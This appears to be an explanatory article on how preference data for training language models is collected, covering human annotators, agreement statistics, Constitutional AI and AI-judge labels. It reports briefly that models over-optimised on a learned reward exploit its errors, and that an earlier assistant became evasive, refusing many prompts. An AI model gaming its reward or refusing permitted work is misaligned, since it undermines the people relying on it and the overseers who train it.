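# Human preference data collection research after the shift to AI feedback and synthetic data

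## What is preference data, and who or what supplies it?

Preference data are records of which of several answers a rater judged better, or how good the rater judged each answer to be. Developers use them to train and evaluate language models. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which does not necessarily teach it to follow instructions or answer questions helpfully. Using people's preferences to train it to do so is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a textbook on the method.

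A rater is the person or model that gives the judgment. In the early research, this was nearly always a human annotator, meaning a crowdworker, contractor or expert paid by the developer. Ordinary users also supply judgments when they choose between two answers a chatbot shows them or press a thumbs-up button. From 2022 on, developers turned increasingly to AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare, score or check answers. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

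Judgments make good training material because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea before chatbots, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious formula to optimise. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked better, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to train the robot.

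### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying his book, Lambert uses a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Suppose the model in training writes two answers. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes it to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks A, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer go into the dataset.

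The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. Answer A is more informative than B, but it is also slightly longer and more technical in tone, and any of these differences could have been the reason. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes both are wrong.

From many such records the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually itself a language model, with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. To learn scores from choices it needs some assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

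P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula was used long before anyone applied it to language models. In the review *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable applications of paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

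If the reward model scores A at 2.4 and B at 1.4, the gap is 1, so a rater should prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same 73%, because only the gap enters the formula. A score therefore has no meaning on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from its training rather than reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

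Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each pair the developer computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the rater made. A confident wrong prediction costs far more than a hesitant one:

| Gap (r_A − r_B) | Predicted chance that the rater prefers A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
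|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

In the last step, the language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran this pipeline at OpenAI to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for an initial round of training, then ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning step used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. During that step, the team subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from its starting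 point, because a model optimized too strongly for a learned score will exploit the score's errors. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the earlier 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Raters never see most of the answers that their choices help shape. This makes the method efficient but risky, because errors in the labels spread to prompts that no rater checks. Some later methods, most notably direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the pairs instead of using a separate reward model, but the pairs still have the same faults.

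The Bradley-Terry formula also rests on assumptions that often fail in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: that preferences are transitive (a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that one number can capture everything the rater cares about, that only the gap between scores matters, and that it makes no difference which annotator is judging. If half the raters firmly want a brief explanation of the sky and half firmly want a detailed one, the pooled share is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, the same as if no rater had a preference. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature", which seems right. It has lasted because it works well enough and is easy to compute.

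### How far raters agree

One check on labels is to give two raters the same pairs and count how often they choose alike. The raw percentage flatters them, though. Two people who flipped coins would still agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

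Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is close to life: the InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. AI judges can land in the same region. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, had eight AI judges compare pairs of answers, and in one of its two conditions they agreed on 73.3% of overall preferences, with a kappa of 0.47. (The figure is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

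Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label, so it is not always 50%. If both raters pick the first answer 80% of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. The same 73% raw agreement then gives a kappa of only 0.16. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test language models, warns of this effect in its own data, where one model sometimes wins most of the comparisons.

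The cause of a low kappa is easy to misidentify, however. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of the effect of one dominant category. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, which is roughly what two evenly used labels produce. Unless the study used several labels, the drop from 0.80 to 0.59 is just the ordinary correction for chance.

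### Noise and bias

Kappa measures whether raters agree with each other, not whether they are right. To assess their accuracy, it helps to separate noise, which is error that averages out over many judgments, from bias, which pushes judgments in the same direction each time.

Suppose that careful readers with plenty of time would prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and a developer estimates this figure from quick labels. If the raters' errors cancel out on average, 100 labels will typically give an estimate between 50% and 70% (a 95% interval), so the developer can barely rule out a tie. Another 1,000 labels narrow the range to between 57% and 63%, so the developer can remove most of the random error by buying more labels.

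If B is the longer answer and raters favour length, some raters who should choose A will pick B. If this happens in 15 of every 100 comparisons, the expected share for A falls from 60% to 45%. With 100 labels, the estimate falls between about 35% and 55%, and with 1,100 it falls between 42% and 48%. The extra thousand labels don't reduce the 15-point error, but they remove the developer's reason to doubt the result. In the Bradley-Terry model, the true share corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A, and the biased share to a gap of 0.20 in favour of B. A reward model that fits the biased labels will therefore score B higher, and training will push the language model towards the answer that careful readers like less.

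Plain carelessness does much less damage. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a rater may make a mistake however obvious the better option is. Random answers at that rate would turn a true 60% preference for one option into a measured 59%, which is slightly weaker but still favors the same option.

Human preference data contain plenty of bias in this sense. Lambert's chapter on the subject lists biases toward long answers, certain formatting, strong openings, and answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's stated beliefs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. High agreement does not rule out bias, because raters who share a bias agree more often. Adding raters may not help either. In *LLMAdBench*, the pooled votes of the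 AI judges did worse than a single small model trained on human preferences, and the paper concludes that extra judges do not necessarily add independent measurements. The result is consistent with the judges sharing errors, though the small model also had the advantage of being trained on the kind of preference in question.

### Feedback without annotators

AI feedback is training signal from an AI judge instead of an annotator. The judge may apply a constitution, a written set of principles supplied by the developer, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. It may also use a rubric, a list of separate criteria, often weighted, that the rater marks as met or not met. For the sky question these might be "mentions scattering" and "is one sentence long". A verifiable reward uses code or a known answer, instead of a judge, to determine whether the output passes. In one of Lambert's examples, the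 prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g, which a few lines of code can check. Developers can also use such constraints to create preference pairs without a rater, by running the prompt once with the constraint and once without it and recording the first result as the chosen answer. Synthetic preference data consists of pairs whose answers, labels or both come from models or rules.

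Code can't check whether the goldfish poem is good. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and developers still have to choose between people and AI judges to supply them. His book gives a rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are the opposite. If this is right, buying more labels helps with the noise in human labels but not with the bias in AI labels. Human labels can only be low in bias in a relative sense, given the human weaknesses he lists, and developers have to measure whether the rule holds for a particular task.

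Four areas of research addressed these problems while the raters were people, and each has fared differently since AI judges arrived. Research on interfaces covers what the rater sees and can do on the screen, which Lambert considers "more of an art than a science" because so few people have studied how small changes affect the result. Research on disagreement focuses on whether two annotators who choose differently have made an error or simply want different things. Research on formats compares ways of asking for a judgment: a pairwise comparison of two answers, with or without the option of a tie, or a pointwise score for one answer at a time. Research on quality control is about catching careless or dishonest raters, for example with gold items, which are test questions to which the developer already has a trusted answer.

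## How were human preferences collected when training relied on them?

Developers worked out much of how to collect preferences while building particular models, and described it in method sections and appendices. In six papers from 2017 to 2023, collection grew from a few contractors signing up for time slots in a spreadsheet to repeated rounds of paid annotation on each new version of a model.

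### From video clips to text

Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Most of the contractors knew neither the environments nor the algorithm. They pressed an arrow key to choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and the team dropped the pairs marked "can't tell". The paper reports no screening test and no agreement rate. For one task, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves.

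Contractors received a few lines of instructions for each task, telling them to pick the clip in which better things happened, using a short order of priorities. For one robot, the first priority was that its centre moved to the right, and height broke ties. For another, called Ant, the first priority was standing upright. Labels made under that rule trained a better robot than synthetic labels computed from the task's own reward formula, which the team credits to the instruction. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so the team used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

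*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. The team bought labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, whose freelancers read a passage with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. Showing four at once spread the time spent reading the passage over more options. To screen the freelancers, Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, used the questions on which several of them agreed as a gold-standard test, and removed freelancers who did badly on it.

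The team believed it needed labels on the model's newest answers during training, and it retrained the reward model 19 times over a run. Labels were used so quickly that by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels could already be in the reward model. The gold items also came from the original model, so they looked less and less like the real questions as training changed the model's style.

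The summarization model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Annotators nonetheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. They liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate, since the instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying. If so, the ratings erred systematically in favour of copied text rather than at random.

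In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what annotators rated worst. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model ended up producing only that kind of text, even from innocent prompts. This happened overnight while the researchers were asleep. They suggested giving every annotator a way to halt training, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

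### Closer contact with annotators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with a slower process. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches, which left time to check the work. Before hiring at scale, they made many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators, and then drafted instructions.

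The researchers recruited annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies. Candidates went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and after some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

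The website first showed annotators the summaries without the post, and they wrote down their interpretation of each one. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confidence that A was better to confidence that B was. The written guidance listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to style. Annotators were told they would learn to trade these off through practice.

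Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so that the team could measure agreement and show people where they differed from others. The team also had a shared chat room, and researchers held office hours and sometimes made video calls to discuss disputed cases. Because the researchers worried that annotators' standards would drift over the months, most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written ones. The preference between those two stayed roughly constant.

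### InstructGPT's screening test

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the onboarding and the chat room but gave annotators a much wider range of prompts, some on sensitive subjects. They wanted people who would notice harmful content and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Candidates from Upwork and Scale AI took a test in four parts:

1. They flagged prompts and answers likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
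2. They ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, and this question was a way to cover a broad range of groups without doing so.

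The team looked for about 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the writing, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final selection by judgment. Reaching 75% agreement on ranking is hard, since researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Once hired, annotators saw one answer at a time next to the prompt. They rated its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to that prompt and were encouraged to give ties. The team dropped an earlier question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the text.

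### Ranking helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

The written instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations begin by defining the three criteria. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, even if the question is badly phrased, and doesn't ramble. It also avoids unwarranted assumptions, such as that "the president" must mean the American president. A truthful answer doesn't make things up, and it corrects a false premise instead of hedging. A harmless answer avoids physical, psychological and social harm, as well as bad real-world advice.

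The instructions then tell annotators how to settle conflicts. For most tasks, the more truthful and harmless answer should rank higher. The more helpful answer should rank higher only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. If two answers are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators should rank the one more likely to hurt the user lower, or mark a tie if they can't tell. In borderline cases, they should consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

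When labelling training data for the reward model, annotators put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, whereas the evaluation reversed that order. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet promoting a herbal remedy. One answer is lively and overstates the evidence, and the other is accurate and dull. An annotator labelling training data could reasonably pick the lively leaflet, but the evaluation rules favour the accurate one because medical advice is high-stakes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that what they really cared about was truthfulness and harmlessness. They left the conflict in training to later work because it raised hard questions about when a model should refuse a request. They also revised the instructions during the project, so labels from different months may not reflect the same criteria.

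### Fewer definitions at Anthropic, and degrees of preference at Meta

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave crowdworkers much more freedom. They mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because the aim was to test the training method rather than define the terms. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and received two possible answers at every turn. According to Lambert, they marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no tie, and could add notes or rate the whole conversation.

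Bai and colleagues collected preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, rather than ranking one criterion above the other. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful answer. The team warned them that they might see upsetting text and said they could switch to the helpfulness task.

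Collecting the two datasets separately kept each question simple, but the conflict between them then had to be handled in training. A reward model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, although a model trained on both could learn both. The harmlessness conversations also got steadily worse as they went on, and the team thought this probably made them poor material for teaching good behaviour.

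Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also focused on helpfulness and safety. Its annotators compared two answers and marked one of four degrees of preference. Anthropic had reduced its eight-point scale to a plain choice before training, but Meta used the degrees. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta added a margin to the reward model's loss, so that the model learned to score two answers further apart when annotators saw a bigger difference. In the formula from the previous section, a margin of 1 means subtracting 1 from the gap before computing the loss. A correct prediction with a gap of 1 then has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart.

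Meta also combined its own labels with public datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore trained its reward models partly on the judgments of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had applied their own ideas of what was helpful.

### How often annotators agreed

The table gives agreement rates from the three OpenAI text projects. Figures in brackets are corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, assuming raters use every option equally often.

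| Project and task | Chance | Annotators with each other | Annotators with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive continuations, best of four | 25% | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries, best of four | 25% | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries, pairs | 50% | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
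| Ouyang and colleagues, screened annotators | 50% | 72.6% (0.45) | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened annotators | 50% | 77.3% (0.55) | – | – |

(The figures for the first project come from the table in its appendix. In the main text, the authors give 38% and 46% as the rates between themselves and the annotators.)

The corrected figures suggest that researchers were about as consistent with one another in 2019 as in 2020, although the raw rates of 61% and 73% look far apart. The main change was that annotators agreed with researchers more often. The 77% is somewhat high because it comes from comparisons between summaries by one early model, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% across the whole training set.

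Agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to compare. In the same project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons reached about 95%, so discussion resolved some of the disagreement.

Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the annotators' errors had been independent, agreement would have been about 81%. The gap suggests that they tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, either because they made the same mistake or because the choice was close. The team still usually collected only one label per pair, because it preferred labeling more pairs to making each label more certain.

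### Why collection went in rounds

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, but training the language model changes its answers. Suppose an early model explains why the sky is blue in a few vague words, and annotators nearly always prefer the longer of two attempts. The reward model learns that longer is better, so the language model learns to write 600-word answers, though no annotator has compared two answers of that length. In a new round of collection, annotators compare these long answers and can start choosing the shorter one.

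When Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the video game Pong using only labels from the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training depended on the task. Fresh labels made no difference when the model continued stories in a cheerful tone. For summaries, annotators preferred the model trained with fresh labels about 65% of the time over one trained on the same number of labels of the original model's outputs, though the team warned that results varied a lot between runs.

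One proposed compromise was to collect a batch of preferences, train on it, and collect the next batch on the new model's answers. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly and found that crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly better. An experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported this finding. Meta gathered new preferences before each round of tuning *Llama 2*, reasoning that the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection for that model. Meta used six rounds for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and paired answers from two different models to get more variety.

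In practice, collection was often less orderly. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic plan for which models to draw answers from, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

### What the field believed by 2023

By 2023, it seemed normal for annotators comparing pairs of model answers to agree a little over 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called their agreement rates "quite high" given the complexity of the task. Researchers usually explained disagreement by saying that the comparisons were difficult and subjective. The idea that the disagreement itself held useful information appears mostly in a separate line of research.

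Selecting annotators carefully and giving them detailed instructions had also become standard advice. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends both and describes how researchers label a small sample, measure how well each annotator agrees with their labels, and choose the best annotators as "super raters".

The evidence for this advice was thin. Most controlled experiments tested when to collect labels and how to train on them, though some early ones tested comparisons against scores. The four papers with OpenAI authors report no experiment that randomly assigned similar annotators to different instructions, screening tests or interfaces. The improvement between 2019 and 2020 doesn't show whether the advice worked either, because the team changed the instructions, annotator training, timing and model size all at once.

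Some results suggest that stricter selection of annotators doesn't always help. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others, and the reward model did not improve. Low-confidence labels were also worth keeping. However, these annotators had already passed a threshold, and the team had fired the weakest, so the result provides little evidence about hiring without any check.

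InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, and preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often. The main purpose of the screening was to find people who would notice harmful content, which overall agreement does not measure, so these results don't show that the screening failed. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and the choices of those in the group left out 69.6% of the time.

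## How far has AI feedback replaced human preference labels?

In the published recipes for several open models, AI judges or simple rules now supply all the preference labels. Developers of closed models publish less but probably still buy human judgments as well. The change began when a single company replaced one kind of human label.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with AI feedback guided by 16 short principles. Anthropic's crowdworkers had accidentally taught its earlier assistant to be evasive by rewarding replies such as "I can't answer that" to harmful prompts, and the assistant sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. Fixing this with human labels would have required new instructions and a new dataset. Bai and colleagues also argued that people can read a list of principles but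 can't summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

The first stage teaches a model to give better answers by example:

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt meant to provoke harm. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The developer's program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
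3. The program asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against hacking.
4. The program repeats this with other principles until there are four revisions. The developer then trains a fresh model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

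The second stage produces preference data. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model, the judge, receives them as options A and B along with a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the pair of probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word of its reply.

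A label can therefore be a probability, such as 70% for A, instead of a plain choice. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two reward scores, and the loss rises if the gap grows beyond that. With a label of 100%, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the judge reasoned step by step first, it usually gave probabilities near 0 or 1. They then limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

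Human annotators still supplied over 40% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, which included 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and about 42,000 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But the comparison was not entirely fair, because these evaluators were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, while the crowdworkers who provided the older labels had no such instruction. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the new instruction rather than the AI judge.

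Too much training with this method made the model harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Making the same correction with crowdworkers would have required another round of labelling.

### The same pairs with human and AI labels

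In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human labels more directly with those used in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They took pairs that annotators had already labelled, from OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a small language model.

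The AI judge received instructions, the text and two answers. It first explained which answer was better and then chose "1" or "2", and the team recorded the probability of each. Because the order of the answers affected the choice, the team ran every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the results. If answer A got a probability of 80% when shown first and 60% when shown second, its label was 70%.

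People then evaluated the trained models, with three raters for each item. In the table, "starting model" means the model before reinforcement learning.

| Result | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
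| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Before adjusting for length, the differences for summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and raters were evenly split when they compared the two trained models directly. The adjustment estimates how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the starting model's. It removes much of the apparent improvement in summaries for both kinds of label.

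The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. For helpfulness, they matched 67.8% of held-out human labels, against 76.0% for those trained on human labels. The models trained on human labels had an advantage because their training labels came from the same source as the held-out ones. The language models trained with the two kinds of reward model were still about equally good, so a label source can do clearly worse on this test without producing a worse language model.

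The experiment shows only that AI labels did as well as two existing human datasets, with one small model and three tasks, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Lee and colleagues did not collect new human judgments as the model changed, a practice earlier projects had found useful, and they did not hire specialists. They wrote that the judgments of trained human experts should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

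They also tried removing the reward model. During training, an AI judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10, and that score was used as the reward. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a model trained with the same judge's labels and a separate reward model. One likely reason is that the reward model had learned from old answers, while the judge could assess each new one. Human annotators could not easily replace the judge, because training would have to pause after every batch while they scored the answers.

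### UltraFeedback

Lee and colleagues relabelled existing pairs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a large general dataset, from scratch, mainly for researchers who could not afford annotators. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from weak open models to GPT-4 so that the answers would differ in quality.

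GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its prompt resembled guidelines for annotators and described what each score meant. GPT-4 received all four answers together, to keep its scoring consistent, and had to give reasons.

A developer can turn the scores into pairs by averaging each answer's scores. An answer that scores 5, 4, 5 and 4 averages 4.5, so if another averages 3.25, the higher-scoring answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Four answers give up to six pairs per prompt, or about 384,000 in total. The dataset has 340,025, presumably because answers with equal scores form no pair.

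A reward model trained only on these labels correctly predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human-labelled training data raised this to 71.0%, but that data came from the same sources as three of the four tests. On the fourth test, which had no matching training data, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels seem to have taught the model those annotator groups' preferences, with little sign that they improved its judgment in general.

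In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his book, Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wave of work on direct preference optimization.

### How well early AI judges agreed with people

Researchers trusted GPT-4's labels partly because of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and role play. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 also compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the team counted a tie if its choice changed with the order.

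The table shows results for the first question in each conversation and from a smaller check by Cui and colleagues, in which three students compared 400 pairs. Figures in brackets are corrected for chance, as in the previous section.

| Study | Chance | GPT-4 with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, without ties | 50% | 85% (0.70) | 81% (0.62) |
| Zheng and colleagues, with ties | 33% | 66% (0.49) | 63% (0.45) |
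| Cui and colleagues, with ties | 33% | 60% (0.40) | 56% (0.34) |

The first row became the best-known result, but it excludes about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Many of the remaining pairs were also easy to judge, because the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, to GPT-4. Agreement was about 70% when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% when they were very unequal. Training pairs often contain two answers from the same model, so they probably resemble the harder cases.

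GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but a judge can do this just by matching the majority, without detecting anything that people miss. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A on every pair. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 80% of the time. In the check by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with individual students 60% of the time and with the majority of the three students 69% of the time.

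Lee and colleagues similarly compared their judge's 78% agreement with human choices on summary pairs to the 73–77% agreement among people in OpenAI's summarization project. But the 78% covers only pairs on which the annotator had expressed high confidence, which are easier to judge.

These figures describe judges from 2023. Lambert writes that, starting with GPT-4, models became reliable enough to judge answers, and that developers now train leading models extensively for the task because laboratories and their customers depend on it. He still considers them biased. The 2023 results explain why researchers changed their practice, but they are a poor estimate of how a judge performs today.

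### Pairs without a judge

The most radical replacement uses no rater at all. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt to a small model and an even smaller one from the same family, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. Some of these labels are wrong because the smaller model occasionally writes the better answer, but the method only needs the larger model to be better on average.

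Geng and colleagues tested delta learning against Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The original Tülu 3 recipe collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models with around 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, but took the chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. The Allen Institute later used delta learning in its Olmo 3 models.

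In this recipe, the chosen answers came from a model no stronger than the one in training, so one would not expect copying them to help. But a pair can still teach the model through the difference between its two answers, as an experiment with formatting shows. The starting model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference brought the number down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

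The model had learned the direction of the difference between the two examples and gone far beyond either. Weak answers are therefore useful for training, but the model can also learn accidental differences between them. If the larger model in each pair also tends to write longer answers, training may exaggerate length along with quality, with no rater to catch the problem.

The effect was much smaller when the difference was in general quality. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average on eight benchmarks by 0.4 points. Training it with the labels reversed lowered the average by 0.7 points. The benchmarks mostly measure skills such as knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so success on them doesn't show that the method can replace people in judging which joke is funnier or which refusal is more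 tactful.

### The difference in cost

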